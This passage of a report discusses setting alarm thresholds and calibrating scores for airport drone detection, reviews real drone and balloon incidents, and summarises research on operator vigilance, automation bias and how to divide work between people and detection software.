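- *p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The costs depend on the response, so one airport needs several thresholds. Suppose a miss costs 1,000 units, and a false alarm costs 1 if the airport turns a camera, 20 if it sends a patrol and 250 if it closes the runway. The airport should then turn the camera when the probability of a threat exceeds 0.1%, send the patrol above 2% and close the runway above 20%. C_miss should include only the harm that the response would have prevented. If closing the runway would prevent only half the harm, C_miss falls to 500 and the threshold for closing it rises to 33%.

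Closing a runway at a probability of 25% is right under this rule, even though three out of four such closures will prove unnecessary. A single false alarm is therefore poor evidence that the threshold is badly set.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how much worse than a false alarm an existing threshold treats a miss. This is perhaps its most useful form for anyone who inherits a system. At the 1% setting in the table, the average alarm has a 4.5% chance of being real, but the weakest track that still triggers one has only about a 0.2% chance. Whoever chose that setting acted as if a miss were about 520 times as bad as a false alarm. At the setting where half the alarms are real, the ratio is about 8. Quite possibly nobody intended either ratio, since anyone who keeps the factory setting accepts its ratio without having seen it.

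One weakness of the rule is that it treats every false alarm as equally harmful. The hundredth false alarm of a shift probably does more harm than the first, because operators who rarely see a real threat check less carefully. Limiting the number of alarms per hour is a crude way to account for this.

### Who should choose the costs

Closing a runway harms airlines and passengers, while missing a drone endangers the people on board an aircraft. The supplier faces neither harm, and may favour a low threshold because missing a drone at a demonstration loses the sale. An operator with a long queue of alarms has reason to prefer a high one. It is better for the organisations that decide on the response to set the threshold. At an airport, those are the airport company, air traffic control and the police, under rules that the aviation regulator can inspect.

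Choosing how much weight to give missed threats and false alarms is a form of oversight, and in some ways a stronger one than approving alarms. The choice determines in advance which mistakes the system will make most often, and an operator can't undo it, because tracks below the threshold never reach the screen. People may refuse to put a price on a plane crash, but they can usually judge the ratio, such as how many needless closures they would accept to prevent one collision.

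A written record should include the answer, the resulting threshold, the expected false alarms and misses, and the name of whoever approved it. Later changes, including those the software makes by itself, need the same record. When a SAPIENT fusion node lowers a sensor's sensitivity in a noisy sector, it in effect gives less weight to a miss there.

### Calibrated scores

The cost rule works only if the scores behave like probabilities. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings, gives the usual definition of a calibrated detector as one whose predictions with a score of 0.8, for example, are correct about 80% of the time. If software gives a score of 30% to tracks that prove hostile only 3% of the time, an airport with a 20% threshold will repeatedly close its runway unnecessarily.

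To measure calibration, engineers take tracks already known to be threats or harmless, group them by score, and compare each group's average score with the share that were threats. The average gap, weighted by the number of tracks in each group, is the expected calibration error. When threats are rare, this average can hide a serious error. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 tracks are harmless and score close to zero, while the other 100 score 90% and 30 of them are threats. The gap is 60 percentage points among the tracks that raise alarms, but the average over all tracks is about 0.6 percentage points.

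*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Kuzucu and colleagues found a related problem in common test methods, which measure calibration on one set of detections and accuracy on another. They instead measured both on the detections that pass the threshold, which an operator would see. Good calibration isn't enough by itself. At the example airport, software that gave every track a score of 0.05% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling threats from other tracks.

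Engineers repair calibration by fitting a correction to labelled examples kept out of training. In temperature scaling, they divide every raw score by the same number before converting it to a percentage. For instance, a raw score of 3 converts to 95%, but to 82% after division by 2. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, replaces each score with the share of real threats among examples with similar scores, and never gives a higher score a lower probability. Neither method makes the detector better at separating drones from birds, so the ROC curve stays essentially the same. The correction changes the probability assigned to each raw score, and therefore the raw score at which the cost rule sets the threshold.

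The largest correction is often for the base rate. Developers often test on collections in which half the objects are drones. A well-calibrated score of 90% on such a collection means that the evidence raised the odds of a drone from even to 9 to 1. At the airport, the odds start at 5 to 9,995, so the same evidence gives a probability of only 0.45%. With the costs above, that justifies turning the camera but not sending a patrol.

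### When the site or season changes

All these corrections assume that conditions stay as they were when someone labelled the examples. If migrating geese double the number of harmless tracks in October, the example system will raise 200 false alarms a day and only 2.3% of its alarms will be real, even though the system has not malfunctioned. If geese also look more like drones than the resident gulls do, the system will flag a larger share of harmless tracks. Fog may lower the scores of real drones until they no longer trigger an alarm.

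*Generalization Under Scrutiny* warns that a detector in a new setting can become overconfident or underconfident, and that this varies with the kind and size of object. Temperature scaling doesn't solve this, since it needs labelled examples from the new setting. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) finds that methods meant to work without those labels overestimate the network's accuracy in the new setting, because they still calibrate on data from the old one. It proposes calibrating on the new data with a more realistic estimate of accuracy.

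Recalibration also can't recover information the sensor failed to capture. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes two experiments with road scenes. In one, Oksuz and colleagues applied thresholds set on one image dataset to another, and the detector's errors were mostly misses. In the other, isotonic regression made the confidence scores more accurate in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Both teams set their thresholds once, on familiar data, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions.

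An airport can collect its own labels without much extra work, because operators already record whether each alarm was real. Those records cover only tracks above the threshold, so someone should also check a random sample from below it. Even without labels, a sudden change in the daily number of alarms is a reason to recheck the calibration.

### The radar filters of February 2023

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had spent days crossing North America. Two days later, General Glen VanHerck, the commander of NORAD, briefed reporters on earlier flights. Four previous balloons had approached or crossed the United States without anyone detecting them in real time, according to Erickson's summary of the briefing in *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023).

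NORAD's radars had a threshold for speed. VanHerck said, according to DefenseScoop, that operators set "velocity gates" to remove slow-moving clutter, and that NORAD had adjusted some of them. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general, told PBS that raw radar data can overwhelm operators, so they remove whatever doesn't fit the threats they expect. Balloons didn't fit because they drift with the wind. The filter kept the screens manageable, but operators couldn't see on them what it had wrongly removed.

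With the new settings, NORAD saw many more slow objects, though there may not have been more of them in the sky. The White House (2023) cited VanHerck's view that the enhanced radar might at least partly explain the increase. According to Glesby and Lackenbauer (2025), three more shootdowns followed, over Deadhorse in Alaska on 10 February, the Yukon on the 11th and Lake Huron on the 12th. On 16 February, President Joe Biden said that these three objects were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or research institutions.

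Weather services alone release well over a thousand balloons a day worldwide, so the share of threats among newly visible slow objects was bound to be low. Under the cost rule, a looser radar filter can be combined with a strict threshold for firing a missile, and it makes the strict threshold more important. Officials also argued for shooting because the objects flew high enough to endanger airliners. That danger counts as a cost of a miss whoever owns the balloon, but the same argument would apply to many otherwise harmless balloons.

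Anyone who compares the number of objects before and after a change to the alarm threshold needs to know when the change was made. Otherwise, they could mistake its effect for a new threat.

### Sorting the drone sightings of 2024 and 2025

People watching the night sky also have a threshold for reporting a drone, and news of drones lowers it. In late 2024, thousands of Americans reported drones over New Jersey and other states. From September 2025, similar reports closed airports in Europe. Paternoster and Schumann (2025) reviewed public reports from more than 24 European airports for Euronews and found that drone disruptions had quadrupled since January 2024. Their count doesn't show how many of these disruptions involved an actual drone.

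Several reviews tried to find out. The American counts below come from a joint statement by four federal bodies. AAAE (2024), the airport executives' association, reproduced the statement, and WOKV quoted its list of explanations. The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025) summarises a study by the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Danish armed forces reviewed their own reports in Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026). sUAS News' *Pano Investigation* (2026) describes the state of the Belgian prosecutor's inquiry.

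| Sightings | Reports | Confirmed | Explained | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and other states, late 2024 | Over 5,000 | No count | Lawful drones, aircraft, helicopters and stars, without counts | About 100 leads in mid-December |
| 11 European countries, August to November 2025 | About 60 | 4 involving Russian drones | At least 14, of which 3 were hobby or tourist drones | 40 |
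| Danish military sites, 22 September to 6 October 2025 | Just under 200 | Drones in "several cases", without a count | No count; one object may have been a glider | No count |
| Belgium, October and November 2025 | About 40, in 29 case files | None | No count | No conclusion on origin by April 2026 |

The 100 American leads were unconfirmed sightings, which Fortune (2024) described as credible enough to investigate further. The FBI and DHS had announced on 12 December that they had no evidence of a threat and were still checking whether the objects were drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DHS and FBI Issue Joint Statement on Drone Sightings in NJ*. In January 2025, the White House said that the aviation regulator had authorised many of the drones for research and other purposes, and that hobbyists had flown many others.

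In Trouw's figures, the unresolved reports outnumber all the others. The share of sorted reports that involved a drone could be anywhere from about 12%, if none of the 40 unresolved ones did, to 81%, if all of them did. That range is too wide to work out a false alarm rate or calibrate anything from these records. The Insider describes how the same uncertainty leads to disputes. The International Institute for Strategic Studies counted 144 incidents in 13 countries and thought it highly likely that Russia-linked ships had launched drones. Critics objected that no control signals, wreckage or video tied any drone to a ship.

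Drone reports often stay unresolved because there is no recorded evidence to check. Dutch air traffic control (LVNL) explains in *Drone safety events* that it usually has only the pilot's account, and that pilots find it hard to judge a drone's height and distance.

Copenhagen Airport suspended flights on 22 September 2025. The closure lasted three hours, and Denmark banned civilian drone flights nationwide (DroneXL, 2025). On 23 September, the police attributed the drones to "a capable operator" (TimesLIVE, *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say*, 2025). After a nine-month investigation, they closed the case, unable to confirm or rule out that there had been any drones (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*, 2026). Suspending flights may still have been the right decision, because a moderate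 probability of drones was enough to justify it. Calling the operator capable required much stronger evidence, including proof that there was a drone.

Belgium took weeks to correct a mistaken drone sighting. The defence minister, Theo Francken, had shared a video of what he said was a large drone over Brussels airport, but it showed a police helicopter. The public broadcaster VRT found no evidence of hostile drones. The defence ministry replied that the security services still considered Russian involvement the most plausible hypothesis (The Brussels Times, *Francken under fire as investigation condemns his €50m anti-drone plan*, 2026). The annual report of skeyes, the Belgian air traffic control company, shows drone reports rising from 8 in 2024 to 46 in 2025. It attributes 24 of the 46 to "overflights" in November, a word that treats the reports as confirmed.

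The Danish armed forces had made the same mistake and caught it within a week. At first they headed every report "drone incident", even if nobody had validated it. On 29 September they changed the heading to "report of an air observation", and from the next day they assessed how likely each object was to have been a drone. The forces reviewed their own work and left out the police investigation, but they were frank about the gaps. Reports increased just as the forces put more soldiers on watch. Nobody knew how much drone activity was normal over the bases beforehand, so nobody could judge how unusual the situation was.

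One evening at the Borris training area, soldiers fired 43 shots at an object that several witnesses placed 150 to 200 metres up. A flight-tracking service had matched a sighting 15 minutes earlier to an airliner at 2,800 metres. A later check found no relevant air traffic over Borris at the time of the shots. The review does not establish what the soldiers fired at. It concludes that the forces need equipment that measures distance and records radar tracks, pictures and sound, by day and by night.

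## How well operators catch the machine's mistakes

Once an alarm has passed the threshold, an operator can improve on the software only by correcting its mistakes, and loses part of that gain by overturning correct answers. If the software mislabels 10 of 100 objects, a reviewer who corrects 6 of those labels but wrongly changes 3 of the other 90 reduces the errors from 10 to 7. Experiments on attention, rare targets and computer advice give some idea of how often people do each, although most participants were students or members of the public.

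### The clock test

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for German submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more submarines as a flight went on, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

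Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes Mackworth's test, in which a pointer moved round a blank white dial one step a second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the participant had to report each skip. One movement in 100 was a skip, which made skips far more common than hostile drones are at most airports.

Participants missed more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session. The National Academies put the loss at about 10% after half an hour, followed by a slower decline over the remaining hour and a half. People who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered completely.

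Mackworth tried other ways to keep people alert. Some participants had to listen for a telephone message while they watched. This made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Others had a second display that showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, and were told to expect more signals at that point. They did no better than people without the display, which suggests that a warning at the start of a shift may not keep a crew attentive.

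Later experiments found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it comes in the first 15. Often the operator can still see the signals as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them. As people learn how rare the signals are, they want stronger evidence before reporting one, so they miss more signals but also raise fewer false alarms. No log records this change in their threshold during the watch. People lose the ability to tell signals from background mainly in harder tasks, with faint signals or many events a minute, and a busy radar picture in rain has both.

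### Targets that seldom appear

A skipped step on Mackworth's clock was visible for only a second, whereas an alarm on a modern display can stay until someone dismisses it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and the work of radiologists and baggage screeners, who can look at an image for as long as they like but still miss rare targets.

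People miss targets more often when targets are rare. When the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of artificial baggage images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect with moving displays.

Professionals also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe gave breast-screening specialists the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30% of them in routine work, where cancers are rare, and 12% in a setting where cancers were common. The images were equally hard in both settings, so the difference probably came from what the specialists expected to see.

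People may miss rare targets because they give up a search sooner when they seldom find anything, or because they get so used to pressing the "nothing there" button that they press it too early. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* considers these early presses part of the cause in some circumstances. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. An undo button would help an operator who pressed too early, but not one whose attention had drifted.

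Threats to an airport or a ship are much rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of searches from a phone game about airport security to study items that hardly ever appear. The detection rate fell by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in an item's frequency. Extending this logarithmic trend to one hostile drone a year would be unwise, but the data give no sign that detection stops worsening at a frequency of 1%.

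### Frequent false alarms

People who hear many false alarms may respond to the next one slowly or not at all, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In 1995, James Bliss and two colleagues used alarms to interrupt students doing a demanding task, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real.

An operator who did the same with the airport system described earlier, where 4.5% of about 105 daily alarms are real, would respond to about 5 alarms a day. If the operator chose them at random, they would include a real one only about once every five days. The software would catch 95% of the hostile drones, but the airport would act on about 4% of them.

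Real operators do not always behave this way. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined almost 500 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Nearly half the alerts were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. A likely reason is that controllers already had both aircraft on their radar screens and could judge each alert at a glance, while the students could only guess. An airport operator who needs ten minutes to check an alarm falls somewhere between the two groups, and faces a much higher share of false alarms than the controllers did.

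### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

False alarms make people distrust a machine. The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for this bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a study of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

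After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could keep their first answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether they said it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

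Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge of AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, experience and familiarity into one index of AI background. With other factors held constant, people at the bottom of the index switched answers 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI overestimate what they know, while those who know more have also learned its limits.

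The curve measures reliance, which differs somewhat from bias because switching to a correct answer is sensible. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The top of the curve is also based on only 25 participants, those who answered both knowledge questions correctly.

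Horowitz and Kahn defend using a lay sample by arguing that fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification and that there is no reason to expect them to differ from the public. The practice scores count against that argument, because a crew that recognises the aircraft can check the machine's judgement against its own.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested the argument directly by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets averaged 77% in practice and the civilians 52%. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was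 wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to the adviser's record. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people turn down good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably misleading because it seems to include trials in which the participant had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to reject. The calculation covers 516 cadet trials, about the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). It would cover far fewer trials if it included only advice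 that contradicted the cadet.

The cadets' lower rate of accepting wrong advice is more convincing, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference, because the academy selects its cadets, those in the study volunteered, and the civilians had answered three years earlier. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it can't show how a sonar or radar crew would perform several hours into a watch. It also couldn't measure what people do when a machine fails to raise an alarm, which is the more dangerous error in threat detection.

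Better software may make the operator's task harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Research on rare targets suggests a possible reason, which is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and a more accurate machine produces fewer wrong labels for the operator to find.

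### People with AI against the better of the two

Suppliers often show that operators do better with their software than without it. This doesn't show whether an operator using the software does better than the software alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined both questions by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

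People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23. That second gap was 0.27 in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an operator does when deciding whether an object is a drone or a bird.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI in both.

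| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel task, people barely beat chance, so they had no sound basis for overruling the AI, and they made its results worse.

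For drone detection, this suggests comparing operators and software at different distances, since an average over all distances would hide where operators help. They probably help most when the object looks large but the software performs poorly, as with the big, obvious drones that one infrared detector often missed. When an object is only 7 pixels across, an operator who overrules the software's label may be guessing.

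Two years later, the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers, and the researchers hand-checked 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, they fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The earlier pattern therefore also holds for generative AI. The 2024 figures are still the closer match for someone who runs a radar or sonar classifier, because the update leaves out simple classifiers.

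An average loss of accuracy isn't enough reason to remove the operator. The law may require a person to decide. Accuracy scores also usually count every error equally, even though mistaking an airliner for a threat is far worse than mistaking a gull for a drone. The results do show that adding a person doesn't necessarily make a system more accurate.

### Checking the same picture

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that people and AI often make different kinds of errors, which is the main reason to expect a team to outperform either one alone. Much of that advantage can disappear when the reviewer works from the machine's own evidence.

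The rates in this example are invented. Suppose that software mislabels 100 of 2,000 objects. A reviewer who works independently, with a second camera in another position and no label on the screen, catches 80% of the mistakes and misses 20, or 1% of all objects. Now suppose that the reviewer sees only the software's picture. In 40 of the 100 cases, the picture is clear but the software got it wrong, for instance by drawing a box around lettering on the screen, and the reviewer still catches 80%. In the other 60, the picture would mislead almost anyone, for instance because a bird looks like a drone at long range, and the reviewer catches 20%. If the screen also shows the software's label from the start, the two rates might fall to 60% and 10%.

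| What the reviewer sees | Caught, clear pictures (40) | Caught, misleading pictures (60) | Mistakes left | Share of all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence, no label | 32 | 48 | 20 | 1.0% |
| Software's picture, no label | 32 | 12 | 56 | 2.8% |
| Software's picture and label | 24 | 6 | 70 | 3.5% |

The reviewer now catches 30% of the mistakes instead of 80%, so the system as a whole makes three and a half times as many errors as its planners expected. A second reviewer looking at the same picture would add little, because whatever misled the first would probably mislead the second.

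A common proposal is to make operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. In this example, that would recover only the 14 mistakes lost to the label, while a second camera would also recover the 36 lost to the picture. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, one of which was to have them answer first. Taken together, the three methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice among the 199 participants more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that worked best, so a crew might look for ways around them. The aircraft experiments can't add to this evidence because every participant answered before seeing any advice.

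When operators answer before seeing the software's answer, the log also shows how often the two disagree and which turns out to be right. Answering first takes time, which airport screeners often have but the crew of a ship under attack does not.

### Explanations and confidence figures

In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence figures significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call that finding exploratory because experiments with explanations may also differ from the rest in other ways. They don't report that explanations help people and AI together outperform whichever does better alone.

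How well operators catch mistakes probably depends largely on whether they can check the machine's explanation. If the machine reports a propeller rhythm, the operator can compare it with the lines on a sonar display. An explanation such as "the shape and movement resemble a drone" gives the operator nothing to check and may simply sound convincing. Summarizing earlier research, Kahn and colleagues write that designs that make people verify an output work best, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

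According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, people relied less blindly on an AI's assessment of job candidates when it rated them on several factors instead of giving one overall score. Reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision didn't help. An on-screen warning that "the operator remains responsible" is therefore unlikely to make operators check more carefully.

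Confidence figures can reduce checking. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. The best policy in that experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people, who could see the AI's prediction.

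That policy would save an airport a lot of staff time, but its safety depends on how accurate the confidence figures are. If the detector labeled a balloon a drone with 92% confidence, no operator would check the label. The airport would also need people to check a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

### Inserted test cases

Airport baggage scanners in many countries insert a false image of a gun or bomb into the X-rays of some bags, then display a message that it was a test. Authorities use this mainly to train and monitor staff, but it might also improve detection by making targets seem less rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners examined five sets of X-rays. They found a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set, where weapons were common, and the improvement lasted into the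 fifth, where weapons were rare again.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students who searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. The researchers scattered 50 extra trials among these, each containing a T and followed by feedback. With these added, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with 32 students and two possible targets, the share of targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

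The benefit was limited to targets that appeared in the test cases. In one experiment, 160 students searched for both a T and an O. Some saw test cases containing only one of the letters, and they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested this was because the test cases drew people's eyes first to shapes that resembled the test target, and didn't make them search more of the screen. A control room that used recordings of only one popular drone as test cases might train its operators to find only that model.

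The evidence is also mixed on how well the method works. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each image. Still, few alternatives have done well. Becker and colleagues list several that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at.

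Test cases also take staff time. In the first experiment with students, test cases raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% at the example airport, where about 5 of 105 daily alarms are real, supervisors would have to insert about 28 test alarms a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take operators almost five hours a day. A few a day would be more realistic, and would at least show whether operators still catch a threat.

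The system must keep every test case away from anyone who might act on it as real, to avoid a repeat of the 1979 false alarm. It should therefore show a simulated drone only on the operator's screen, tag it with a hidden marker in the log, and tell the operator it was a test as soon as they respond.

### Shorter watches

Mackworth's result directly supports breaks, since half an hour away from the clock fully restored performance. A strict rule of half an hour on and half an hour off would double staffing, from 24 to 48 working hours a day for each seat. Because much of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, even a half-hour watch doesn't prevent all of it.

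Watching Mackworth's clock is also duller than most real shifts. Operators talk to colleagues, answer the radio and steer cameras, which may keep them more alert or may distract them, as waiting for the telephone distracted Mackworth's participants. A control room can use its own records to check whether operators catch fewer test cases late in a watch than early in it. If they do, shorter watches are worth paying for. If the catch rate is low throughout, the cause is more likely to be rare targets or poor pictures, and breaks won't help with either.

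## Dividing the work and designing the operator's display

Breaks and test cases don't help an operator who has no time to look at the evidence. How much time the operator has depends largely on which steps the designers automated and what they put on the screen.

### Four functions, each with its own degree of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can choose a different degree of automation for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic, so calling a whole system "automated" or "manual" can be misleading.

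| Function | Low degree | Middle degree | High degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Operator steers the camera | Software points the camera at a track the operator selects | Software selects the track and points the camera |
| Analysing information | Operator compares the sensors' displays | Software proposes a label and shows the evidence | Software labels every object and hides the birds |
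| Selecting an action | Operator looks up the procedure | Software recommends a response | Software chooses the response |
| Carrying out the action | Operator phones the control tower | Software drafts a message for the operator to send | Software sends the message |

A supplier's claim that a person is "in the loop" usually refers only to the bottom row.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an operator who no longer steers the camera has to notice when the software has pointed it at the wrong object.

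Across 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, more automation tended to improve results while it worked and worsen them when it failed and people had to take over. The average correlations were 0.51 and −0.34. In the six experiments that compared software that only analysed information with software that also selected the action, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90, although the second figure seems to come from only two experiments. Designers therefore have some reason to be more careful about automating the choice of action than the analysis.

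Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex systems, and most participants were students. The automation also failed completely, so people knew they had to take over. A detector that labels a drone as a bird gives the operator no sign that it has failed, so the experiments may understate the danger of automating analysis.

### Four questions for each step

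To divide the work, designers can start by listing every step the system performs, including those nobody sees, such as deleting clutter. They then ask four questions about each one.

1. How fast must it be? If a person can't finish in time, software has to do it. People can still decide beforehand when to switch it on and with what settings.
2. Can someone undo an error? If a mistake is cheap to reverse, software can act first and the operator can correct it.
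3. Does the person have evidence the machine lacks? This could be a view from another camera, a call to the control tower or knowledge of a fireworks display that evening. Without any such evidence, approval mostly adds delay.
4. What happens if the person is absent? The system will do something when nobody responds, even if that is nothing, and designers should choose it deliberately.

The table applies these questions to an airport.

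| Step | Time available | Can an error be undone? | Person's extra evidence | If nobody responds | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting clutter | Under a second | Only if the system keeps the data | None at that speed | Deletion continues | Software, with a person reviewing samples |
| Pointing the camera | Seconds | Yes | Seldom any | Camera turns anyway | Software; operator can take over |
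| Labelling the object | Under a minute | Yes, until someone acts on it | Known flights, other views | Label stays provisional | Software proposes, operator decides |
| Dismissing an alarm | About a minute | Not once the drone has arrived | Known flights, other views | Alarm goes to a second person | Operator |
| Closing the runway | About a minute | It can reopen, but delays remain | Controllers know which aircraft are landing | A named deputy decides | Controller or supervisor |

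Errors in deleting clutter are among the hardest to undo because nobody knows they have happened, even though this looks like the most harmless step in the table. The answer to the first question is different in mine hunting, because an analyst has time to review discarded sonar contacts.

Sometimes no division of the work is satisfactory, because a step is urgent and irreversible and the operator has nothing to check it against. The designers then need to change the step. For example, a sensor further out would give the operator more time, and a two-minute hold on departures is easier to reverse than a runway closure.

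### Working out a time budget

If a drone flies straight towards a runway at 20 metres a second and the system detects it 2 kilometres away, it will arrive in 100 seconds. The table shows the drone's distance from the runway at the end of each step, for detection at 2 kilometres and at 1 kilometre.

| Step | Duration | Time elapsed | Distance left, detected at 2 km | Distance left, detected at 1 km |
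|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the track | 5 s | 5 s | 1,900 m | 900 m |
| Pointing the camera | 10 s | 15 s | 1,700 m | 700 m |
| Operator's check | 20 s | 35 s | 1,300 m | 300 m |
| Call to the authority | 40 s | 75 s | 500 m | Drone has already arrived |

With detection at 2 kilometres, 25 seconds remain for the response. With detection at 1 kilometre, the drone arrives 25 seconds before the call ends. The general rule is:

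time left = detection distance / speed − total time of the steps

The system therefore has to detect this drone at least 1,500 metres away to finish the call in time, plus another 20 metres for every second the response takes. If stopping departures takes 30 seconds, the required distance is 2,100 metres, so detection at 2 kilometres is slightly too late.

The detection distance in this calculation must be the drone's distance when the system detects it, not when it comes into view. In the US tests described earlier, one short-range radar typically took about 31 seconds to locate a drone in view. The drone in this calculation would fly 620 metres in that time. If it came into view at 2 kilometres, it would arrive about 6 seconds before the call ended.

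The operator also needs evidence to judge during those 20 seconds. With the 100 mm lens from the earlier example, the drone would be only 4 or 5 pixels wide throughout the check. By the rule of thumb for human viewers, the operator couldn't reliably tell that it was a drone until it was 250 metres away, when 12.5 seconds would remain. For the operator to identify it during the check, the airport would need a longer lens or another source of evidence, such as a radio receiver that recognises the drone's signal.

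If the process is too slow, starting the call to the authority earlier saves more time than removing the operator's check. The check takes 20 of the 75 seconds, and the call takes 40. If software sends the authority a provisional warning as soon as it confirms the track, the call can run while the camera turns and the operator looks. The process then takes 45 seconds, which leaves 55 seconds with detection at 2 kilometres and 5 seconds at 1 kilometre.

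The drawback is that the authority will receive warnings about gulls. The example airport has about 105 alarms a day, fewer than 5 of them real, so the authority might soon stop taking the warnings seriously. The airport could limit provisional warnings to tracks that would reach the runway before the ordinary process ended.

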